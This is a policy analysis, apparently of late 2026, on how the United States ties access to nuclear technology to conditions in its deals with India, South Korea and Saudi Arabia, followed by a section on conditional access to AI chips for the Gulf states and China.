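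India chose which facilities counted as civilian. Its 2006 separation plan would place 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building under inspection by 2014. Six of these were already subject to inspection, or soon would be, because their foreign suppliers had required it, so the plan added eight. India also opened parts of its Hyderabad fuel complex and two stores of used fuel to inspectors, and it agreed to shut down CIRUS. It kept inspectors out of eight power reactors, its fast breeders and its weapons plants. India alone decides whether a future reactor is civilian.

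Congress passed a law in December 2006 that let the President waive the requirement for safeguards on all of India's nuclear activities. At the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which works by consensus, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to hold out for firmer limits, including consequences for another test. The group granted India an exemption on 6 September 2008, a day after India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promise not to test. Unlike the US waiver, the exemption does not end automatically if India tests. The 123 agreement between the two countries followed in October and gave India advance consent to reprocess American-origin fuel, provided it built a new safeguarded plant to do so.

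Supporters say India was never going to disarm, and that the deal brought it partly into the non-proliferation system. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, backed the deal on those grounds. Supporters can also point out that India has kept its testing moratorium and that, unlike Pakistan, it had no record of selling weapons technology. India has since bought uranium from several countries, and its Additional Protocol took effect in 2014, though it requires much less than the IAEA's model version.

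Critics reply that imported fuel for civilian reactors lets India save its own scarce uranium for bombs. In 2005 the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam recommended classing as many reactors as possible as civilian for that reason. The deal also put no limit on India's production of bomb material. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and was refused. Since 2009 it has blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, citing India's stocks. China later built two more reactors in Pakistan. It defended them as part of an older contract, but most suppliers thought their rules forbade the project.

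The critics are more convincing about weapons. Inspecting eight more reactors does little to restrain a government that may leave eight others uninspected, and India had observed its test moratorium for seven years before anyone offered it concessions. The supporters' case rests more on diplomacy, since the United States gained a closer partner in Asia, which it wanted with China in mind. The commercial gain was small. By 2025 no American company had started building a power reactor in India, partly because a 2010 Indian law could make suppliers pay for accidents.

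### South Korea asks for what Japan has

South Korea and the United States began negotiating a replacement for their 1974 agreement in October 2010, and the talks lasted almost five years. Orta (2026), in *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*, reports that Seoul asked for advance consent and argued, as it still does, that Japan's long-term consent had set an unfair precedent for which allies could reprocess.

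According to Kim and Hibbs, American officials answered that Japan had been reprocessing since 1977, had always been in good standing, and did not border North Korea. They did not expect Seoul to build a bomb, but they worried that consent would make it harder to turn down other countries. They also wanted to preserve a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas renounced enrichment and reprocessing, even though North Korea had long since broken it.

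The 2015 agreement postponed the decision. Robert Einhorn, the chief American negotiator, described the position as "not now" rather than "no, never". A joint commission of senior officials would look for acceptable ways to enrich uranium and manage used fuel, and any enrichment it approved would have to stay below 20%. South Korea could research the first stage of pyroprocessing, a way of treating used fuel with molten salt and electricity that Washington regards as a form of reprocessing.

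The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* treats this agreement as a set of restrictions on what the United States supplies, which is narrower than the ban newspapers often describe. In principle, South Korea could enrich uranium if it got both the uranium and the technology from other countries. It has not tried, probably because it does not want to risk losing American cooperation.

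The commission met in 2016, 2017 and 2018 and then stopped, while diplomats dealt with a dispute between the American company Westinghouse and South Korea's reactor builder. A ten-year joint study of pyroprocessing ended without a clear result. South Korea had accepted a procedure with no deadline and no agreed criteria for approval, so it had little legal ground to complain when the process stalled.

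### The summit of 2025 and the stalled talks

Donald Trump changed the American position at a meeting with President Lee Jae Myung in Gyeongju on 29 October 2025. In a fact sheet released on 13 November, the White House said the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the existing agreement and subject to American law. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to work on "avenues to source fuel". *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* (Davenport, 2025) describes this as a break with a long-standing policy of both American parties.

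What South Korea gave in return was mainly outside the nuclear field. The same fact sheet covered $350 billion of South Korean investment and American concessions on tariffs. The United States also needs South Korean industry for its own reactors. An American official called the participation of Korean companies almost mandatory (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). But the United States has a commercial reason to resist South Korean enrichment. The same official said Washington had put about $3 billion into enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and abroad, and a South Korean plant would take customers from it.

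South Korea wants standing approval for reprocessing and low-level enrichment, close to what Japan has, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026). Its commercial case for enrichment is better than most countries'. It runs 26 reactors, well above the ten or so that Urenco's experts thought an enrichment plant needed, and The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US begin nuclear talks on Seoul’s submarine, fuel-cycle bids* notes that no other country with comparable nuclear capacity imports all its fuel. Russia supplied 45% of South Korea's enriched uranium in 2024, according to Orta. The case for reprocessing is weaker. Storage pools at the oldest plants will fill up by the early 2030s, but dry casks would relieve them sooner than a reprocessing plant, which nobody has designed yet.

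Formal talks opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026, after several months' delay. Over two days the delegations agreed to aim for quick results and to review progress during the year (Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* (2026)). They have not held a second round. South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays in the investment projects held up the security talks (Ji's *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (2026)). The security promises are not legally tied to the investment promises, but Washington has in effect made them wait for the investments.

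The most recent sign of movement, a modest one, came on 4 December, when the South Korean ambassador to Washington, Kang Kyung-wha, said she hoped a meeting between Lee and Trump at the G20 summit on 14–15 December would help restart the talks. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says*, a South Korean official adds that the Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, could be harder to persuade.

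### Fuel for submarines

The submarines need a separate agreement because the 2015 one forbids any military use of the material it covers. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Seoul is seeking an arrangement under Section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act, which deals with military cooperation. South Korea's arms procurement agency approved the basic plan on 6 November 2026, with work to start in 2027 and the first boat to enter service in the late 2030s. South Korea would make the reactor fuel itself from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%, but nobody has agreed to supply the uranium.

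Submarine fuel also creates a gap in inspection. Article 14 of South Korea's safeguards agreement allows normal safeguards to lapse while material is in a permitted military use, on terms the country arranges with the IAEA. No country has yet concluded such an arrangement. South Korea gave formal notice in September 2026 and held its first technical meeting with the agency in October. A South Korean official described the arrangement as effectively a precondition for getting fuel (Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*). At the IAEA's Board in November, China objected that all member states should agree before such talks proceed. The United States answered that the agency already had the authority to negotiate (VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*).

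A supplier might reasonably find this request harder to grant than the civilian one, because enriching uranium to nearly 20% takes most of the work needed to make bomb material, and inspectors cannot visit a submarine on patrol.

### Does each concession become the next demand?

Opponents of every concession have predicted that other governments would ask for the same, and some have. South Korea cited Japan's treatment in 1975 and has cited it again since 2010, and Pakistan cited India's. The UAE has a contractual right to raise the matter if a neighbour gets better terms. In January 2026 four Democratic senators warned Trump that weaker terms for South Korea would make it "harder to hold the line on Saudi Arabia", in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). After the United States announced its Saudi agreement, South Korean officials in turn said it had "indirect" implications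 for their own talks, according to Connery (2026), in *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation*.

Asking has rarely been enough, however. Pakistan never got an exemption. South Korea pointed to Japan for decades without result, and when Trump finally shifted, South Korea was offering a very large investment. It also had its own reasons for wanting the technology, since it had tried to buy a French reprocessing plant long before Japan had advance consent. Precedents seem to make it harder for a supplier to justify a refusal, but do less to limit its ability to refuse. Washington can still say no to Seoul, but it has to explain why Japan's plutonium is acceptable, and part of the reason is that Japan built its plant first.

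### What a good record should earn

A long record of compliance is a reasonable argument for easing the terms. If they never improve, a government that has kept every promise for thirty years is treated like one that has just signed, and its voters may wonder what the restraint was for. South Korea has had an Additional Protocol in force since 2004, and the IAEA has concluded every year since 2007 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The American ambassador to the agency cited both facts in South Korea's favour in November (VOA's *미국 “IAEA-한국 핵잠 검증 협의 환영*).

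South Korea's record has flaws. Besides the old plutonium experiment, the country admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers without declaring it. Former President Yoon Suk Yeol suggested that South Korea might need nuclear weapons, and the senators' letter cites surveys in which up to 70% of South Koreans favoured having them.

A clean record is also evidence about past governments, but a plant will operate under future ones. Japan is the usual model of good behaviour, yet in July 2026 its defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called for a more open debate on nuclear weapons while the government was considering revising its 1967 pledge not to make, possess or host them (Johnson (2026), *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). In an April poll, 75% of Japanese wanted to keep the pledge, so a bomb is not close. But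 Japan already has the plutonium, and the United States gave its long-term consent in the 1980s, when such a debate would have seemed far-fetched.

Japan and India already had the technology when they won their concessions, and the United States badly wanted both countries on its side. Compliance did not earn them these terms. Japan had belonged to the NPT for only fifteen months when it got permission to run Tokai, and India had never joined. South Korea has almost twenty years of clean findings but no plant, and it is still waiting for a similar concession. A government looking at these cases could conclude that it is better off building early and negotiating afterwards.

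A supplier that wants to reward good behaviour instead could do so in reversible steps. For South Korea, that might mean consent to enrich uranium up to 5% in a sealed plant, for a fixed number of years and only in the amounts its reactors need. The consent would lapse if the IAEA could no longer give its yearly conclusion. A smaller step would need no new consent. South Korean companies have signed a non-binding agreement to explore investing in Centrus, an American company with an enrichment plant in Ohio. A stake in Centrus would give South Korea a claim on fuel without centrifuges at home, but Seoul has been asking for Japan's terms for fifteen years and is unlikely to see a stake as equivalent.

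## Judging a live agreement: the United States and Saudi Arabia, 2026

Saudi Arabia wants much the same technology as South Korea but has far less use for it. It has no power reactors, and its one research reactor, made by an Argentine company, still has no fuel. Oil and gas generated about 99% of its electricity in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). The government plans two large reactors on the Gulf coast, and the approved bidders are Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean. The energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, has said the kingdom wants the whole fuel cycle and hopes to export fuel. The Arms Control Association notes that a joint IAEA and Nuclear Energy Agency publication called some Saudi uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine.

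The United States negotiated with Saudi Arabia on and off from 2012, but the Saudis would not give up enrichment or accept an Additional Protocol. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they see the protocol as scrutiny the NPT does not require, and complain of double standards because Japan and India got better terms. The second Trump administration dropped both demands. The two countries' energy ministers signed a 30-year 123 agreement in July 2026, and Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August with a separate safeguards agreement and two classified letters.

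### What the United States may hand over

The agreement authorises sales of reactors, equipment, low-enriched uranium and information about the fuel cycle, as FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) sets out. In return, Saudi Arabia makes the standard promises under the nine criteria of Section 123. The terms on enrichment are new, and they work in stages:

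1. When the agreement takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study. Conversion turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need. The study covers the commercial case, the IAEA's ability to apply safeguards and the risk that weapons will spread.
2. After the study, uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing". The governments would also consult on transferring sensitive technology and on the legal steps each of them would need.
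3. Enrichment may not exceed 5%.
4. To go above 5%, up to a limit of 20%, the two governments must first complete another study on enrichment at that level.

The United States therefore keeps a consent right and has not given advance consent. Even a favourable study would not oblige it to agree. But the agreement goes further than the 2015 agreement with South Korea, because the Saudi study is to look for technologies that the United States could develop or demonstrate at home and then deploy in Saudi Arabia. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, even in a sealed plant.

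Leaks had led Richard Nephew, a former State Department official, to expect a worse agreement. In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (War on the Rocks, 2026), he welcomes the decision to study conversion together with enrichment. A country with its own conversion plant can make feed gas for a secret enrichment plant as well as a declared one, and Iran's conversion work in 2005 led to its referral to the Security Council.

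### Is the black box in the text?

Press reports said the United States would build and run any enrichment plant as a black box, keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. FDD finds no such terms in the agreement. Nephew argues that the agreement has the same effect, because it bars the transfer of "restricted data", a legal category that includes secret information about producing enriched uranium. An American company that explained its centrifuges to Saudi engineers would break the law.

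Both are right about the text, but a ban on sharing secrets is only part of a black-box arrangement. It does not determine who would own the plant, who would work there, or what would happen to the machines in a war. The Arms Control Association also notes that Saudi Arabia will have to license the plant and describe it to the IAEA, so the Saudis could lawfully learn some information about it.

It is also unclear whose centrifuges a Saudi plant would use. Those at Urenco's plant in New Mexico are not an option, because the United States has promised to send that technology only to the country it came from. The other American options are small or unfinished. The United States is also already short of enrichment capacity, and a ban on Russian fuel imports is due to apply fully after 2028. A Saudi plant is therefore unlikely to open soon after the two-year study.

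### What inspectors gain and what they lose

Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, but until 2024 it used an exemption for countries with very little nuclear material, which suspended most of the checks. The new bilateral safeguards agreement adds to those checks. The IAEA would carry it out, and the agency's Board must approve it before any joint nuclear work begins.

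The extra powers apply to "covered sites", where the two countries work together. The table compares those powers with those in the Additional Protocol, using the Arms Control Association's reading of the text.

| | Additional Protocol | US–Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the extra powers apply | Nuclear sites and supporting locations throughout the country | Covered sites only |
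| Notice of an inspection | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on site | The same, at covered sites |
| Information from the state | Nuclear research, manufacturing and relevant imports across the country | Buildings and research at covered sites, manufacturing linked to the agreement, imports from the United States, and a ten-year fuel-cycle plan |
| Uranium mines and mills | Included | Apparently left out if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
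| Environmental samples | At particular locations and over wide areas | At particular locations |
| A suspicious place that nobody declared | The IAEA can ask for access to resolve a question | The two governments consult the IAEA "without delay" |

The two arrangements are nearly equal at a covered site, where inspectors could arrive at short notice, take samples and check whether the Saudi account of it was complete. An American-built enrichment plant would probably get about as much scrutiny as one in a country with the protocol.

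The difference is in the rest of the country. If inspectors suspected a centrifuge workshop outside Riyadh, the bilateral agreement would entitle them to a consultation but not a visit. They would also have less information on which to base a suspicion, because Saudi Arabia would not have to report on research or manufacturing unconnected with the American deal. According to the administration's own assessment for Congress, Saudi Arabia denied reports of a uranium mill built with Chinese help and declined to comment on a reported undeclared site near al-Uyaynah. There is no evidence that it has broken its NPT obligations.

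Nephew replies that under the 2009 agreement, the IAEA can demand a "special inspection" anywhere in the kingdom when the matter is essential and urgent, and can report a refusal to the Security Council. He adds that the IAEA found Iran in breach under an agreement of this older type, not under the protocol. But Iran was voluntarily applying the protocol from 2003 to 2006, when the IAEA was building its case, which weakens the example. Special inspections are also better suited to cases where the IAEA already knows where to look. Nephew accepts that the narrower terms may make it harder for the IAEA to reach its broader conclusion about Saudi Arabia.

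The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. His opinion deserves weight because his inspectors would carry out the inspections. But he had to choose between these extra powers and none, since Riyadh was refusing the protocol.

### Two secret letters

Readers can answer some of the questions in the debate from the public text, but others depend on the two side letters, which members of Congress can read but not discuss. One letter reportedly deals with the preference for American suppliers. The Arms Control Association thinks the letters may also contain the terms of any enrichment plant.

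The most important of these terms is a ten-year clause reported by the Wall Street Journal. If the joint study came out against an American-built plant, the clause would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium on its own or with another supplier after ten years. In the public text, however, Saudi Arabia "agrees to partnering with Qualified Suppliers" for reactors, fuel and every other part of the fuel cycle. These suppliers are companies with American licences or government backing, plus any others that both governments accept in writing. Nephew reads this and similar terms as an American veto over the Saudi programme, but if the ten-year clause exists, that veto could end after ten years.

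| Claim | What the public text shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The deal rules out enrichment | It does not; enrichment needs a study and written consent | Whether Washington has privately said when it would consent |
| Saudi Arabia will get an enrichment plant | It has no right to one under this text | The same |
| Any plant would be a black box | The ban on restricted data points that way | Ownership, staffing and plans for a war or seizure |
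| Saudi Arabia could go ahead alone after ten years | The promise to use qualified suppliers suggests not | Whether a letter says otherwise |
| American companies will get the contracts | They are favoured, but foreign ones can qualify | The details of any exclusive arrangement |
| Inspectors can go anywhere | The new powers stop at covered sites | Nothing in the letters could easily widen them, since the IAEA's Board has to approve the safeguards text |

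In September, two Republican senators, John Kennedy and Rand Paul, joined leading Democrats in asking the administration to declassify the letters. It declined. Jeff Merkley, the Democratic senator leading the opposition, says he has read them and sees no reason for secrecy. A date on which a recipient's restraint expires is a basic term of the deal, unlike centrifuge designs or site defences, which a supplier may have to keep secret. Without that date, an outside reviewer cannot tell how long the American veto lasts.

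### Saudi threats and Trump's promises

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible". The Arms Control Association reported that he said in 2023 that if Iran got one, "we have to get one". Acquiring a bomb would break both the NPT and the new agreement. In its assessment, the administration calls the crown prince's remarks "concerning" but gives weight to Saudi Arabia's repeated support for the NPT.

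These statements matter more than the usual doubts about a recipient's intentions because the Saudi leadership has named the condition under which it would break its pledge. It does not control that condition, and inspectors have been unable to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025. But the statements may be intended mainly to make Washington take Iran and Saudi security more seriously, since a government secretly set on a bomb would have little reason to announce it on American television.

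Trump has described the agreement in ways its text does not support. According to NucNet, he posted that it does not allow enrichment. That is true only in the sense that nobody may start enriching yet. The day after the announcement, he wrote that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel from 2020. The agreement doesn't mention the accords. *Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026), a memo from the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC, compares both statements with the text and asks Congress to demand an explanation.

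Saudi officials have avoided contradicting Trump in public, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. But Saudi Arabia wants an irreversible path to Palestinian statehood before it recognises Israel, and Israel's government rejects this, as The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns* explains. If Trump means what he posted, the agreement could stall even after clearing Congress.

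### The review in Congress

The administration says the agreement meets all nine criteria, so it needs no vote in favour. The 90-day review ends on 14 December 2026. Merkley and his fellow Democrat Edward Markey introduced a joint resolution against the agreement on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Markey called it "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race in the Middle East" (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026).

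As of 5 December, the Senate had not voted and the agreement had not taken effect. Senators expected a close vote in the week of 7 December. Jewish Insider's *Sen. Kennedy says he'll oppose Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that the Senate vote was unlikely to stop the agreement because the House had no vote planned before the deadline. Trump could also veto the resolution, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

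Some steps remain after the review ends. Merkley told the Associated Press that the two governments had yet to exchange several documents needed to bring the agreement into force, which gives Trump a practical way to hold it back. The IAEA's Board must still approve the safeguards agreement. Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress from January, could attach conditions to exports, as Congress once did for China, or restrict export finance. From 2020 to 2025, Congress barred the Export-Import Bank from using certain funds to support nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia until the country met non-proliferation conditions.

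### The case for approval

As most governments read the NPT, nobody can lawfully forbid Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium. Supporters can therefore compare the agreement with what Riyadh might do without one, rather than with the gold standard it has refused for over a decade. Under the agreement, American companies would work inside the programme for up to thirty years. Washington would have a say over conversion and enrichment before either began and would learn about Saudi plans through the studies. Nephew adds that the many duties to consult and disclose widen the definition of cheating, so there would be more ways to catch it.

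This is a good argument as long as the American veto lasts. It is much weaker if a secret letter frees Saudi Arabia from it after ten years, when two large reactors might have only just started running.

Marco Rubio, now Secretary of State, argues that the agreement keeps Saudi Arabia from building its programme with China or Russia. As a senator, he wrote a bill with Markey that would have required the protocol and a ban on enrichment. Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia, according to Al-Monitor (2026). It could plainly do so for reactors, since both countries have been on its list of bidders.

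Russian and Chinese competition is a much weaker argument for helping Saudi Arabia with enrichment. FDD finds no public evidence that either country has offered the kingdom enrichment or conversion, and the suppliers' 2011 rule discourages such sales to a country without the protocol. Russia's Rosatom also prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life, and a customer with its own enrichment plant would need less of it. Competition is a reason for the United States to sell reactors on ordinary terms, but it is a reason to help with enrichment only if Saudi Arabia would refuse the reactors without that possibility. That may well be the case, given more than ten years of failed talks.

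The commercial case is uncertain too. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a partnership worth many billions of dollars over several decades. But similar hopes for the India agreement have largely gone unmet so far. A Saudi enrichment plant would also compete with American fuel suppliers for the kingdom's business.

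### The case against

Opponents worry about what other governments will ask for. FDD counts 51 countries with both a 123 agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Only Argentina and Brazil have a 123 agreement without the Protocol, and unlike Saudi Arabia, they have joint inspections with a neighbour. The administration could try to fit the bilateral agreement under the suppliers' alternative of "appropriate safeguards agreements", but its public assessment to Congress does not address this.

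The UAE can now ask to negotiate terms as good as Saudi Arabia's. The agreement also complicates any deal with Iran, which Trump has asked to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. Iran has always objected to being singled out, and American negotiators would be asking it to accept both the protocol and a long ban while Saudi Arabia had neither. The precedent could do more damage among suppliers, because Washington would have little standing to object if Russia or China wanted to sell an enrichment plant to a country without the protocol.

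Supporters can answer that each case is different and that the United States has not agreed to supply anything yet. That is a fair answer on enrichment, but not on the protocol, which Washington has already waived.

The safeguards do least to protect against seizure of the plant. Nephew says the 5% limit would keep Saudi Arabia "a reasonable distance away" from weapons-usable material. That holds while the plant runs as agreed. A plant that could fuel the two planned reactors would do about 300,000 units of enrichment work a year by the industry's standard measure, or roughly 800 a day. Turning some 600 kg of its ordinary 5% product into one significant quantity of 90% uranium takes about 1,200 units, so the enrichment would take less than two days. Rearranging the cascades would take longer, and Saudi engineers who had never seen the machines might fail at it, so the limiting factor would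 be their skill rather than the plant's capacity.

In ordinary times, Saudi Arabia would have a strong reason not to seize the plant, because it would be robbing the country that protects it. Inspectors would raise the alarm at once, and the United States could cut off arms, spare parts and reactor fuel. The deterrent would be weaker if Iran had a bomb, which is the situation the crown prince's warning is about, because a Saudi government would then need its own bomb only if it no longer trusted American protection. South Korea's president reasoned in much the same way in the 1970s. The plant could also be attacked without anyone seizing it. American officials say Iran and groups it backs have already hit Saudi energy facilities with missiles and rockets.

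### Consent the United States has yet to give

The reactor half of the agreement is defensible because it brings ordinary 123 terms and somewhat better inspection to a country that could otherwise buy reactors from Russia or China without either. The enrichment half is hard to justify on its merits, because Saudi Arabia has no reactors, its uranium ore is costly, and it has declared that it intends to match an Iranian bomb.

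But the agreement postpones the decision on enrichment until after the study, so Washington could still attach the conditions it dropped. It could refuse written consent until Saudi Arabia has an Additional Protocol in force, and insist on a plan for removing or disabling the centrifuges in a crisis. Congress could put the first condition into law without reopening the agreement, and Riyadh would have a reason to accept it because it would get something it wants in return. This would also bring any sale closer to the suppliers' rule of 2011.

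The reported ten-year clause could undo this. If Saudi Arabia can wait out a refusal and then enrich uranium with another partner, it has less reason to accept the protocol. Members of Congress who have read the letters know whether Saudi Arabia could do this.

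## How access to AI chips and models has been made conditional since 2025

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have also bargained with the United States over AI chips, but under a much looser procedure. Congress has 90 days to review a 123 agreement, whereas the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the rules for AI exports on its own. BIS eased them for the UAE on 10 July 2026, with immediate effect and no public comment period, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). AI also has no counterpart to the NPT or the IAEA, so each arrangement contains only the pledges, checks and remedies written into it.

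### A cap for most of the world

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, his administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which tried to set terms for every country's access to American AI chips. It sorted countries into three groups, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains. A small group of close partners could buy the chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, each had a national cap on total computing power.

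Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in a capped country could apply to become a "validated end user" by meeting conditions on security and on its dealings with embargoed countries. It could then import more than six times as much computing power as the cap allowed for its whole country. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of advanced models. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* puts the number of favoured countries at 18.

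The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that hostile governments were already using AI, some of it American, for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The administration also wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails", so it had a reason to allow chip sales as well as to restrict them.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. In its *News and Updates*, BIS objected to the burden on American companies and to "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status. It promised a replacement, but its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

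The Biden rule would have replaced separate bargains with fixed terms, as would the proposal to put the gold standard into every 123 agreement. Nobody enforced the rule, so it provides no evidence on whether its caps and company checks would have worked.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The first Gulf bargain dates from April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's leading AI company. G42's work with Chinese companies such as Huawei had worried American officials, so Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement binds only the two companies, although both governments helped shape it. Chavez (2025) notes in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that its text is still secret.

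In September 2024 the United States approved AI chips for a cloud system that Microsoft owns and runs inside a G42 data centre. This is fairly close to a black-box transfer, because the recipient hosts the machines but the supplier operates them. The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs, not G42's other AI projects.

The plans Trump announced in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 were far larger. The UAE would build a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres, starting with 1 gigawatt. Under a preliminary agreement, the United States would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips a year. American companies operating in the UAE would get four-fifths of them and G42 the rest. Chavez expected the licences to exclude Chinese technology and staff, and to require usage logs, audits and American inspection rights. But in October 2025 the two governments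 were still negotiating the detailed security terms.

Saudi Arabia's buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by the crown prince. In May 2025 it ordered a first batch of 18,000 Blackwell chips from Nvidia for data centres it would run itself. It also announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon, which would run a separate site. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

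The UAE rule of July 2026 went further by removing the licence requirement for UAE government agencies, the local subsidiaries of certain large American companies, and two Emirati companies, which Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* identifies as G42 and Core42. All other buyers in the UAE still need a licence.

| Arrangement | What the recipient promised | Who checks | Remedy |
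|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | To obey US export law, improve security and keep Chinese customers out | A joint committee of the two companies, meant to meet every quarter | Financial penalties, and arbitration in London |
| UAE rule, 2026 | To prevent diversion and misuse, and to match investment in the UAE with investment in American AI infrastructure | A US export control officer posted to the UAE, working with local authorities | Ordinary export penalties; approval of the two Emirati companies lapses after 6 April 2027 unless they have "become U.S. companies" or BIS renews it |
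| Nvidia–Humain sale, as of October 2025 | No public security pledge beyond ordinary export law | Expected licence terms: logs, audits and American inspection | Refusal of the next licence |

None of these arrangements contains a public peaceful-use pledge like the one in a 123 agreement. The UAE's approved buyers include its defence ministry and armed forces. General American bans on dangerous uses still apply, but the main promise is to keep the chips away from third parties, above all China. The United States is treating the UAE as a military partner, and the Federal Register text cites the UAE's help against Iran as a reason for easing the rules.

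The investment pledge also has no equivalent in the standard nuclear criteria, though South Korea's investment offer played a similar role in its nuclear talks. BIS (2026) says the UAE has reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments. On the April 2027 deadline, Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define how an Emirati company would "become" American. G42 therefore cannot tell from the text what it must do to keep its access automatically.

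### Export packages, Pax Silica and chips for China

The US government also wants to increase AI exports. A July 2025 executive order set up the American AI Exports Program to support "full-stack" packages, which combine the layers of an AI system from chips to applications. Existing export controls and policies on end users set the conditions for these sales.

Pax Silica is an American-led effort among governments to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips and other things that AI depends on. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the EU and several European governments joined in late June 2026, while Washington was restricting their access to its best models. Membership therefore did not entitle them to frontier AI. Pax Silica also has nothing like IAEA safeguards, because its purpose is to secure supplies, not to check how members use them.

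Meanwhile, the United States had begun allowing sales of some advanced chips to China itself. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. The seller must show that the sale will not reduce supplies for American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The test can confirm which chip the buyer is getting but not how the buyer later uses it, and the announced conditions include no inspection in China.

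### Chips rented in a third country

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent time on them. In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not make clear whether this covered chips that stayed in a country such as Malaysia while a Chinese customer used them remotely. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

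A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes this route for large customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. Before supplying chips to a foreign data centre, the seller must find out whether any of the centre's customers belong to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.
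2. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.
3. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the centre will give such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one.
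4. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence of its own, even for chips it has already installed. Centres that were serving them before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The rule also covers a customer that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

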